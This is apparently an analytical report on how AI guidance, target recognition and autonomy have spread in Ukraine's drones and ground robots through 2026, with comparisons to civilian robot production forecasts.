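Fibre-optic drones solve the same problem without AI, because the pilot keeps control until impact. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and made more fibre-optic drones instead. Russian developers worked on both technologies at once, probably to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature.

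Fibre-optic cable has since become the main solution to jamming in at least one large part of Ukraine's forces. Fibre-optic drones make up 70% of those the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, says the widespread adoption of AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay described, but the National Guard's figure suggests that the cable is a large part of the solution.

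Fibre-optic drones don't reduce the number of pilots needed, however, because someone has to steer each one all the way. A drone developer in the National Guard told Euromaidan Press (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*) that with autonomous drones, one operator could control strikes on several targets at once. If skilled crews have become the main shortage, AI could ease it in a way that better radio links or cheaper fibre can't.

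### How many drones have guidance

No reliable figure exists for the share of drones with terminal guidance at the end of 2026. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine counts more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in use and more than 200 companies that make AI-enabled drones, but these counts do not measure how many drones carry such systems. Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that more than 30 military formations use TFL-1 and that its design would allow production of hundreds of thousands of units a month, though this is a figure for potential capacity rather than deliveries.

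Ukraine says that AI-assisted strikes increased tenfold in 2026, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article. The period of comparison is unclear, but if it began in January, AI-assisted strikes could have made up at most about a quarter of that month's 105,800 drone hits. A tenfold rise from any larger share would exceed even October's total of 257,264. The actual share in January could have been much smaller.

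If 70% of the National Guard's drones fly on a fibre-optic cable, at most 30% can be radio-controlled drones with terminal guidance. Some fibre-optic drones might carry a guidance module too, but they have less need for one. Azhnyuk's forecast for most drones at the front therefore probably didn't come true in the National Guard, though it may have elsewhere.

### Navigation without satellites

A drone that has lost its satellite signal can find its position by comparing the ground below with stored maps. It can also work out how far it has moved by tracking how the view changes from one image to the next. People still choose the destination and usually the route.

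Autonomous navigation matters most on long flights. According to CSIS, a Ukrainian long-range drone must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border, and its route often has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. Some of the more advanced models use AI to navigate. But software had replaced only a small part of the human work on the Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. The drone still relied on a person for most of its final approach, and one operator received a 15- to 20-page plan with minute-by-minute instructions for each mission.

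In 2026 AI guidance spread to cheaper mid-range drones, fixed-wing aircraft that attack supply routes up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Axe reports that they began hitting Russian convoys relentlessly in the spring and that Ukraine makes tens of thousands of them a year. The best-known model, the Hornet, costs $6,000, has a polystyrene body and flies partly under AI control, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. At that price it can carry better cameras and computers than an FPV drone. Fixed-wing drones were also easier to guide from the start. The Institute for the Study of War reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that terminal guidance normally worked on them, while quadcopters struggled even to get close enough to their targets.

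Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes systems that match terrain to a map for Ukrainian drones, told Euromaidan Press that the neural network is one of about 36 things that have to work together, including flight controllers and pressure sensors. This helps explain why a function that works in a simulation can take years to become reliable in the air.

### Finding and recognising targets

Target recognition is already in mass use on the ground, where computers have plenty of power and analysts can check the results. Ukraine's Avengers software searches video from drones and fixed cameras for Russian vehicles and other equipment, and finds 12,000 items a week, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. The ministry has since reported that the software detects 70% of the equipment that appears in the video, taking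 an average of 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry publishes no rate of false alarms, which would matter more if a drone acted on the results without a person checking them.

A drone's recognition software has to run on a small onboard computer, and the target often appears as only a few pixels. CSIS reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat. Accounts of how well the software works conflict. A soldier quoted by Мартищенко in *«Знайшов – уразив»* was delighted that the AI could mark a target a kilometre away before the pilot had seen it. But an officer of the Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that pilots could spot.

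Both may be right, because the results depend on the camera, the weather and the software's training data. After Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb against Russian airfields, Russia put tyres and different coats of paint on its aircraft to make them harder to recognise. Snow can also make terrain harder to recognise. Ukraine tries to keep up with such changes by giving companies access to 5 million labelled battlefield images.

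The German company Lancelot Systems says its model can identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In a demonstration for Euromaidan Press, this percentage appeared above each vehicle on the screen. Such a number usually expresses the model's confidence about a single image, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Measuring how often the model is right would require testing it on images with known answers.

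Interceptor drones use the same kind of software against aircraft. The Fourth Law sells a module that outlines a Shahed in the thermal camera's image, with a claimed recognition accuracy of around 80%. The pilot still flies the interceptor and decides when to attack. Azhnyuk considers detection easier than control, because two aircraft approaching each other at high speed leave little time for corrections.

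### Choosing and striking without approval

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence states that a human operator makes the final decision on the target and the attack. The French research institute Ifri reaches a similar conclusion about the war in general, and more than a dozen people interviewed by Euromaidan Press said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. In September 2026, the weapons expert McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, still described a battlefield dominated by such drones as yet to come.

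Several reports describe individual strikes or systems that seem to go further:

- In May 2025 a Ukrainian specialist in electronic warfare described a Russian drone that finds, classifies and selects targets by itself and needs no operator to authorise the strike.
- In the same month, a Ukrainian start-up reported the first autonomous missions of a large carrier drone that can release two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials said it could find and strike targets by itself.
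- In January 2026, Le Grand Continent's *Depuis plus d’un an, l’armée ukrainienne teste en condition réelle des drones* (2026) reported several thousand front-line trials of AI drones from a project led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.
- On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. An analysis of the wreckage found that the drone had selected its target with an AI system, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026).

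None of this evidence is conclusive. The carrier drone's results come from its makers and supporters. The trials showed that drones could identify and strike targets, but not whether a person confirmed each one. Wreckage can reveal a computer and recognition software, but unless flight records survive, it is hard to rule out that an operator marked the target first. Together, however, the evidence makes it likely that some drones have killed people without anyone approving the particular target.

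Part of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "without an operator". The headline *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("found it, hit it") continues with "already without an operator", but the soldier's praise for software that marks targets from a kilometre away suggests a pilot was still watching the video. With terminal guidance, too, a person picks the target and the drone flies the last seconds without an operator.

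A person can also decide well before the attack. According to InternetUA's summary of a Financial Times article, operators of some Ukrainian drones set the parameters before launch, and the software can then recognise dozens of categories of military objects. If the drone strikes without further confirmation, a person has approved a type of target in a certain area without seeing the particular vehicle. Officials could therefore claim human control over a drone that critics could call an autonomous weapon.

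At the end of 2026, drones appear to be able to strike without a person approving each attack, and occasionally to do so, but reliable use at scale remains unproven. A National Guard instructor told Euromaidan Press that both armies already had the capability but did not use it widely. The Bumblebee drones supplied by Schmidt's company Swift Beat can work with or without a pilot, so an army could quickly expand autonomous strikes by changing its rules. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. Ukraine's former commander-in-chief Valerii Zaluzhnyi also predicts that by 2027 people will wholly or partly lose their role in decisions about targets, according to Euromaidan Press.

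### Launch, landing and the return flight

Automatic launch and landing matter less for one-way drones than for bombers, interceptors and reconnaissance aircraft. *Ukranian Drones*, a reporter's account of 18 months of visits to makers and front-line units, says that drones already take off and hover without a pilot. CSIS describes fully automatic flights, from take-off to landing, as a way to reuse drones and save money. In The Fourth Law's plan, however, automatic take-off and landing is the last of five stages.

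The company has made more progress with bombing. After an operator marks the target, its TFL-2 module, launched in 2025, flies the attack, drops the bomb and moves the drone out of the area. The pilot then takes back control for the flight home.

The Fourth Law also envisions sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky and launch themselves at incoming FPV drones. They would have to work with almost no human involvement, because an attack leaves only seconds to respond. People would still have to carry the sentries to the trench, charge them and replace the ones that had flown.

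### Coordination and swarms

A swarm, in the strict sense, is a group of drones that exchange information, divide tasks among themselves and adjust when the situation changes. CSIS found only small-scale experiments of this kind in March 2025. Many later systems that their makers call swarms are simpler. According to *Ukranian Drones*, a shared app lets pilots pass control of a drone to one another or coordinate several drones in a closely timed attack. This can save labour and overwhelm a defender, but people still plan which drone attacks which target.

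The Fourth Law, a maker of autonomous systems, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that the term "swarm" is overused and often refers to basic coordination. Drones in a true swarm need to communicate with one another, so they are vulnerable to jamming in a way that a single drone with everything on board is not. The company also expects AI to reduce operators' workload over the next two to three years without replacing them. This caution is more credible than most claims in the field because the company would benefit from excitement about swarms and has little reason to understate its product.

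Russia's clearest attempt at a swarm used drones with wings in different colours, apparently so that each drone could recognise the others by camera without using the radio. Observers saw a group of six in May 2025. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six.

### Russian systems and foreign chips

Russia began using machine vision at the front earlier than Ukraine, with mixed results. It added the technology to its Lancet-3 attack drone in 2023. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then turning away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. In May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that flies to a target its operator has chosen. An analyst from the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russian drones increasingly pursue targets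 by themselves, but that operators generally still select the targets.

The drone with coloured wings, which is probably the V2U, is more autonomous. It carries a Jetson, a small image-processing computer made by the American company Nvidia, and relies heavily on other foreign components, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Thirty to fifty launches a day would come to roughly 11,000 to 18,000 drones a year, less than half a percent of Ukraine's estimate of Russia's FPV output in 2025. Velhan reports that Ukrainian experts believed the V2U was entering mass production.

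Dependence on foreign computers probably doesn't limit Russia much at this scale. It would need fewer than 20,000 of them a year, and small civilian computers are much easier to smuggle than aircraft engines. Equipping millions of FPV drones with Jetsons would be harder, and a Jetson is too expensive for a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukraine also depends on foreign computers. Most of its developers use the Raspberry Pi, a cheap British-designed computer, according to Euromaidan Press.

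The long-range Gerans need less AI than the V2U because their usual targets, such as power stations, don't move. A preset route and fixed coordinates are enough if the drone can keep track of its position despite jamming. Recognition software would mainly help them find trains, vehicles or aircraft. It is unclear how many Gerans, including the newer jet-powered models, carry such software.

Russia may have a bigger disadvantage in data. It lacked an equivalent of DELTA, which supplies video from across the front to train Ukrainian AI. But Russia has been better at mass-producing successful designs, as it did with fibre-optic drones.

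### What a cheap module can add to existing hardware

Terminal guidance spread quickly because the drones already existed. The Fourth Law took almost two years to develop TFL-1, but then more than a dozen manufacturers could fit it to drones they were already making, and users can install software updates within minutes. Other machines already mass-produced could gain abilities in the same way if they have suitable motors and sensors and can be controlled by software.

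Fitting a module still takes some engineering. ZIR System, another Ukrainian developer, needs several weeks to a month to integrate its kit with a new drone model. Ukraine's forces use more than 250 models, so these delays add up. Existing hardware also limits what a cheap upgrade can achieve. An update can't make up for a camera that shows a soldier as four pixels, and better cameras and computers add weight and cost.

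The new abilities are also narrow. Azhnyuk told NPR that the software is very different from the AI that runs in data centres or drives a Tesla. It recognises certain objects and steers towards them. Its spread shows that small, specialised models can take over parts of a job at very low cost, but it is weak evidence about how soon more general AI could run a machine through a whole day's work.

Drone guidance software can also fail unusually often and still be useful, because a drone that misses costs about $450 and the crew can send another. A hit rate of 75% would be excellent for an FPV drone, but a warehouse robot that dropped every fourth box would be useless. Developers of civilian robots would have to make their software far more reliable before they could sell it, even if the hardware and the module were just as cheap.

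## Ground robots as a closer test

Ukraine's ground robots have the same main buyer as its drones, and soldiers rebuild both in front-line workshops. But a ground robot has to cross rough terrain with a heavy load and come back for another trip, as most civilian robots would. The number of ground robots has grown quickly since 2025, but they started later and remain far less numerous than drones. If wartime demand alone explained the drone boom, ground robots should have multiplied about as fast.

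### Orders, deliveries and prices

Ukraine planned to send 10,000 ground robots to the front in 2024, according to a Forbes report cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025). The Defence Procurement Agency actually supplied about 600, according to Hubina's *Ukraine orders about 8,000 military robots* (2025).

The defence ministry set a target of 15,000 ground robots for 2025. In April 2026 it planned to order 25,000 by the end of June, more than double the 2025 total, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). It later described 22,000 as nearly double that total. Together, these comparisons imply that it contracted for 11,000 to 12,500 robots in 2025. The ministry apparently missed its June 2026 target, since in late August it still put its 2026 contracts at "more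 than 22,000" in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026).

| Year | Ground robots | Kind of count |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 | plan |
| 2024 | about 600 | deliveries by the agency |
| 2025 | 15,000 | target for deliveries |
| 2025 | 11,000–12,500 | contracts (calculated) |
| 2026 | 25,000 by the end of June | target for contracts |
| 2026 | more than 22,000 by late August | contracts |

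Going from 600 to 22,000 would be a 37-fold increase in two years, but the first figure counts deliveries and the second counts contracts. The ministry says only that "thousands" of robots reached units in the first half of 2026, including 2,069 through the DOT-Chain marketplace (*Over 22,000 UGVs contracted since the start of 2026* (2026)). Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles* that Tencore, which makes the widely used TerMIT robot, had delivered more than 4,000 robots by July 2026, over an undisclosed period.

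Units paid 487 million hryvnias for the first 1,028 robots they bought through DOT-Chain, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). That is about 474,000 hryvnias ($11,000) each, the price of roughly 25 FPV drones.

KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) values the ground robots made in 2025 at $252 million, almost six times as much as in 2024. Dividing that sum by the number of robots contracted that year gives $20,000 to $23,000 per robot, twice the marketplace price. Robots paid for by volunteers and brigades may explain part of the difference, and the marketplace may sell cheaper models. But if prices really halved, the 22,000 robots ordered in 2026 cost no more than all those made in 2025, and the industry grew much less in 2026 than one would infer from the number of orders.

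### Supply runs and evacuation

Ground robots ran 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). They bring ammunition, food and water to positions that enemy drones have made too dangerous for trucks. A typical load is 200 to 300 kilograms, far more than a heavy bomber drone can lift.

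As defence minister, Fedorov wanted robots to take over all front-line logistics. If every October mission had carried 250 kilograms, robots would have moved about 250 tonnes a day. The real amount was lower because some missions were evacuations. The ministry doesn't publish how much cargo the front needs, so we can't tell how close Ukraine is to the goal.

The number of missions doubled every four and a half months between January and October, but monthly growth slowed from 26% in August to 10% in October. At October's rate, the number would double in about seven months.

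Some of the earlier growth may reflect better reporting, since the points scheme rewards verified robot missions as well as drone hits. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), 67 units reported over 2,900 missions in November 2025, and 167 units reported over 9,000 in March 2026. The average per unit rose only from 43 to 54, so most of the increase came from units that had just begun to use robots or to report them. KSE notes that soldiers often ran robots unofficially in 2025.

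Evacuations show both what ground robots can do and how often they fail. In one operation, a severely wounded soldier was stranded at a position for 33 days. Mines, FPV drones and gunfire destroyed six robots sent to fetch him. The seventh covered 64 kilometres with a damaged wheel and hull and brought him out alive. In another evacuation, an FPV drone hit the robot's armoured capsule, but the soldier inside was unharmed. Many wounded soldiers still distrust the robots, according to KSE.

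### Mines and armed robots

A Land Forces spokesman cited by KSE said that logistics and evacuation make up 47% of ground-robot missions, engineering work such as digging trenches and laying or clearing mines about a quarter, and combat 12%. These shares seem inconsistent with KSE's statement that the vast majority of missions in January 2026 were logistics, so they may cover a different period or set of units.

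A robot clearing mines can miss very few of them if soldiers are to walk the route safely. A commander in the Khartiia brigade told Ukrainska Pravda about a test in which a robot pushed a mine roller over 15 anti-personnel mines. Only two exploded, and the other 13 scattered or ended up on the robot.

Armed robots attract the most attention but do little of the work. One robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in 2025. The unit behind that operation, NC13, has since carried out more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months, according to *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026). But Tencore told Rozouvan that only "a very small number" of its robots serve in combat roles.

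The largest reported robot assault took place near Lyman in the autumn of 2026. Russian sources counted 28 robots, 20 with grenade launchers and eight carrying explosives, and said Russian troops repelled the attack, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. These sources may have exaggerated the number of robots or the success of the defense.

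NC13 says its robots have saved 6,000 lives, but this figure counts the soldiers it would otherwise have sent on its missions, most of whom would presumably have survived. For example, the unit sent two robots carrying explosives to destroy a dugout, a task that can take up to eight soldiers. Ground robots move soldiers from exposed positions to sheltered ones, where the soldiers operate the machines, but KSE finds that the robots have not reduced the number of military personnel.

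### How people control them

An operator usually steers the robot from cover while a reconnaissance drone watches from above. An armed robot needed at least four people in 2025, including the drone crew that relayed its signal. People also load and unload most robots, often in the open, and KSE considers these the most dangerous moments for them.

The radio link is a bigger problem on the ground than in the air, because hills and other obstacles block the signal. Units therefore want robots that can switch automatically between mobile networks, radio relays and Starlink satellites. Operators have also had to move farther back as drones threaten a wider strip behind the front, so robots now need a range of 10 to 15 kilometres or more.

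Fewer than 1% of the systems in combat were truly autonomous in early 2026, according to KSE. Two trials later that year went further:

- In August the Achilles brigade used TerMIT robots with a navigation module on a route that took 17 hours. The module looks for a path or for tracks left by other vehicles and judges whether an obstacle blocks the way, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026).
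- In October a National Guard regiment reported that a supply robot had driven 93% of a 20-kilometre route by itself. An operator took over for 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

Both results come from the developers or the units working with them. The October robot also relied on a 3D laser map of the route that another system had made beforehand. This method suits a supply route that robots use every day better than a rescue from a new position. Tencore is still working on robots that can keep moving without an operator, a radio link or satellite navigation, and says most of the missions its customers want require this.

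The regiment hopes that one operator will eventually supervise several vehicles. That would reduce the number of operators it needs, but not the number of people who load and repair the robots.

### Mud, breakdowns and repair

Lee's concern about repair, which FPV drones don't test, applies fully to ground robots. Driving and firing loosen bolts and damage electronics, so crews have to inspect a robot after every trip. If its machine gun jams, nobody is there to clear it.

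Robots also get stuck in mud, snow and tall grass. One brigade sent a robot with a winch to pull out a stuck one. Russian forces destroyed the robot with the winch, but the other got away.

Many ground robots travel at only 6 to 10 kilometres an hour. A 15-kilometre trip therefore takes 1.5 to 2.5 hours each way, and enemy drones can attack at any point.

In spring 2025, 50 ground robot models had clearance for military use, but units regularly used only 20–30% of them. Khartiia's workshop often replaced the radios, wheels, controllers and motors of new robots before sending them out. Tencore stopped counting its changes to the TerMIT after the 300th. FPV drones need similar rework, but a ground robot has to last for many trips.

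The ministry doesn't publish losses, so one can only guess how many trips a robot survives. Ukrainian units recorded about 171,000 supply and evacuation missions from January to October 2026. That would be about 34 missions per robot lost if they lost 5,000 robots on those missions, or about 17 if they lost 10,000.

Figures for Russian losses are also inconclusive. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The higher figure may include robots that Russia repaired or that Ukraine hit more than once. Still, both counts suggest that Russia also uses thousands of ground robots.

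### How far behind drones they are

The gap between ground robots and drones depends heavily on what one counts:

| Measure | Drones | Ground robots | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units, 2026 | about 10 million (forecast output) | more than 22,000 (contracts) | about 450 to 1 |
| Value of output, 2025 | $6.3 billion | $252 million | 25 to 1 |
| Missions, October 2026 | 265,000–600,000 (estimated strike missions) | 31,398 (supply and evacuation) | 8–19 to 1 |

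The unit count understates how much armies use ground robots, because each one costs far more than an FPV drone and can make many trips. The mission count is a better measure, although it leaves out reconnaissance flights and the robots' engineering and combat work.

Output and use of ground robots have also grown faster than those of drones. The value of ground robot output grew 5.9-fold in 2025, while that of drones grew 2.4-fold. Recorded ground robot missions grew 4.2-fold between January and October 2026, while drone hits grew 2.4-fold. But the agency's orders for ground robots had only roughly doubled by August, while its orders for drones had quadrupled by October.

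But ground robots are growing from a much smaller base, so it is fairer to compare them with drones at a similar scale, where they have spread far more slowly. Even if Ukraine made 20,000 drones in 2022, several times the reported number, output still grew 40-fold in 2023. Ground-robot orders reached 11,000 to 12,500 in 2025 and had only about doubled by August 2026.

### Why they spread more slowly

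Part of the delay came from the government, which was slow to buy ground robots. In the second half of 2024 the defence ministry signed six contracts for them worth 100 million hryvnias, while its drone contracts for all of 2024 came to 114 billion. In the first quarter of 2025 it signed 31 ground robot contracts worth 6 billion, and output rose sharply that year. Parliament exempted the supply of ground robots from VAT only in May 2026, almost three years after it exempted imported drones.

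US spending on ground robots shows how much demand matters. The Pentagon committed just over $115 million to them in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026). That is about half of what Ukraine's 22,000 ground robots would cost at $11,000 each, although the Pentagon is pursuing more complex machines.

However, demand was weak partly because ground robots were difficult to develop and use. Ukrainska Pravda suggests that the ministry may have missed its 2024 plan because the technology was immature or the army wasn't ready for it. KSE adds that drones had ready-made software, training courses and parts, and that buyers had a better idea of what they would get. Ground-robot makers had to work out more of this themselves, so even a large order in 2022 probably wouldn't have made production grow as fast as it did for FPV drones.

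Comparing types of ground robots helps separate the effect of the task from other causes. In 2025 the value of supply robots grew by 556%, while that of reusable armed robots grew by 19%. Both had the same military buyer, and some armed robots are TerMITs with a weapon added. KSE attributes the slow adoption of armed robots to problems with mobility, protection, ease of operation and cost, and notes that supply missions are easier because they stay in territory Ukraine controls. More money and factories could increase the number of robots that carry loads along known routes much faster than the number that have to fight.

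## Drones compared with civilian robots and other production surges

Ground robots spread more slowly than drones even though they had the same buyer, so the type of machine matters as well as the demand for it. Comparing drones with civilian robots, and with other goods that armies suddenly needed, gives a better idea of how much each factor matters. The fullest comparison is an April 2026 Epoch AI study in which Denain and Rivière ask how many robots the world could make each year if robots suddenly became good enough to do most manual work.

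They answer this in two ways. First, they take the current growth of each type of robot and speed it up by as much as past emergencies sped up production of tanks, aircraft and other goods. Second, they work out how long new factories take to build and which parts would run out first. Both methods assume that human engineers and workers run the expansion, so neither includes robots that help build more robots.

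### Five types of robot in 2025

The doubling times below describe the trend from 2022 to 2025. The last column converts them into annual multipliers.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |
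| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |

Humanoid production grew fastest, but from a base of a few hundred machines, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière consider quadrupeds a more reliable guide, because companies buy them for inspection and security work. Chinese manufacturers sell quadrupeds for over 90% less than the American pioneer Boston Dynamics, and the simplest models now cost about $1,600, roughly as much as a good camera drone.

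Robotic arms are the oldest of the five types, and the number added each year is growing slowly. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in its *Press Releases* (2026), counts more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, a doubling time of about 80 months. Because these robots last for years, 5 million of them now work in factories, which is probably more than the drones Ukraine has at any one time.

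### Earlier production surges

To estimate the effect of a demand shock, Denain and Rivière compare annual multipliers before and after six sudden rises in demand. Dividing the second multiplier by the first gives the acceleration:

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
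| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. This range leaves out the highest value, for rubber, and the lowest, for drones. Excluding them matters a great deal because the effect compounds. After three years, output would be 2.7 times what it would otherwise have been with a factor of 1.4, and almost 11 times with a factor of 2.2. Including the two excluded cases would widen this range of outputs to between 1.7 and 100 times.

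The wartime economies had advantages that a civilian robot boom would lack. Governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, and they kept buying until the war ended, when output fell sharply. Even with these advantages, the United States needed four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

Large orders also made weapons cheaper. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) uses an unusually large dataset on US military production in the Second World War to separate two causes of falling costs. It finds that growing production experience and technological progress that would have happened anyway contributed about equally. If the same holds for robots, a surge in orders would lower their price, but by less than if experience had caused the whole wartime fall in costs.

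Artillery shells are a useful comparison because the same war caused a shortage of them. American and European shell output grew 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 16 months. Ukraine's total drone output grew only slightly faster in 2025, by a factor of 1.8. It had grown much faster than shell output before then, when drone makers could expand from a tiny base using parts already on sale.

### Why the drone boom looks so small worldwide

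An acceleration of 1.2 seems far too low for drones, since Ukraine's output roughly doubled each year. The table doesn't include the underlying counts, but most of the explanation can be worked out from other figures.

The row labelled "FPV" most likely describes the whole drone market, including civilian camera drones. Growth by a factor of 1.32 a year comes to a factor of 2.3 over three years. Ukraine and Russia together made about 7 million FPV drones in 2025, so at that rate the world would have made at least 3 million in 2022. Ukraine made no more than 5,000 that year, and hobbyists can't plausibly have bought the rest. The multiplier is also very close to the 1.29 that Denain and Rivière give for drones of all types.

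In that market, Ukraine started out as a negligible producer. If the world made 16 million drones in 2025 after growing 1.32-fold a year, it made about 7 million in 2022. Suppose that output outside Ukraine and Russia then continued to grow at the pre-war rate of 1.11 a year. Adding the two countries' reported output gives these totals, in millions:

| Year | Rest of the world | Ukraine and Russia | Total | Annual multiplier |
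|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.0 | almost 0 | 7.0 | – |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 1.24 |
| 2024 | 8.6 | 3.7 | 12.3 | 1.41 |
| 2025 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 17.6 | 1.43 |

The average multiplier is 1.36, close to the study's 1.32. The calculation is partly circular, because the starting level comes from the study's own growth rate. But the result doesn't depend much on that level: starting from 5 million gives an average of 1.44, and starting from 9 million gives 1.31. A boom in two countries is therefore consistent with modest growth worldwide.

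The choice of period explains a smaller part of the gap. Leaving out 2023, when the two countries still made fewer than a million drones, raises the average multiplier to 1.42 and the acceleration to about 1.3, which is still below the study's range. If Ukraine makes 10 million drones in 2026 and Russia 7 million, as the forecasts and intelligence estimates suggest, the world total would grow by a factor of almost 1.6 and the acceleration would be 1.4, at the bottom of the range.

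The world figure understates how fast production would grow if demand for robots surged worldwide, because most drone buyers were not at war and had no reason to buy more. Ukraine's growth overstates it, because Ukrainian workshops could buy parts from a much larger Chinese industry. In a worldwide robot boom, all manufacturers would be competing for the same parts.

### Gearboxes and factories

The part most likely to run out first is the precision gearbox, also called a reducer, which small drones don't have. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. This suits a propeller, which the motor can drive directly, but a robot's knee has to move slowly and carry weight, so it needs a gearbox to convert the motor's speed into turning force. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of these gearboxes, depending on its design.

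Denain and Rivière estimate how many humanoid robots current parts production could supply by dividing the world's annual output of each part by the number one robot needs. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, which are used in load-bearing joints such as the thighs. Each humanoid needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 robots. Manufacturers also make 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year, which are common in elbows. Each humanoid needs four, so the limit is again 500,000. There are enough torque sensors for 1.25 million humanoids and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Even a hundredfold increase in robot production would not exhaust the supply of cameras, batteries and bearings.

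The limit of 500,000 assumes that robot makers could buy every gearbox in the world, although other industries need them too. It also assumes fairly simple hands. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers adopted similar designs, each robot might need three times as many gearboxes. But a robot that moves boxes can manage with a simple gripper, and better software can sometimes make up for a cruder hand.

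Gearbox production can expand, too. The parts must be accurate to within micrometres, but factories don't need the clean rooms that chipmaking does, and Chinese firms are already investing heavily. Denain and Rivière regard a fourfold increase by 2030 as a reasonable minimum and a 10- to 30-fold increase as plausible if demand surges. Raw materials could become a problem later. A study led by Anthony Ku of Princeton University found that mass production of drones and robots could strain supplies of a handful of critical materials, Space War reports.

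Humanoids also need dedicated factories. A new plant takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Until the first new plants open, output can't grow much faster than it already does. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

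Denain and Rivière estimate that those plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, which looks optimistic. The plants' floor area of 110 million square feet is based on RoboFab, a humanoid factory where the American company Agility plans to have 500 staff in 70,000 square feet. At that density, the plants would hold nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière's estimate assumes that large humanoid plants will need about as few workers as car or battery plants do.

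If RoboFab reached 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year, it would make 12 robots per worker a year. The Ukrainian factory that makes 10,000 drones a month probably makes 240 to 600 per worker a year. Assembling a humanoid would therefore take roughly 20 to 50 times as much labour as assembling a small drone, not counting the labour of making the parts.

### Projections for 2030

In their main scenario, Denain and Rivière assume that a massive demand shock arrives at the end of 2027. They then estimate annual production rates at the end of 2030, first from past surges and then from the limits on factories and parts:

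| Type | Based on past surges | Clearly achievable | More ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

A detailed look at factories and parts considerably lowers the estimates for humanoids and quadrupeds. Manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of fast growth. Drone makers lose less time because they don't have to wait for specialised plants. Propellers would eventually become scarce, but they are much easier to make than precision gearboxes.

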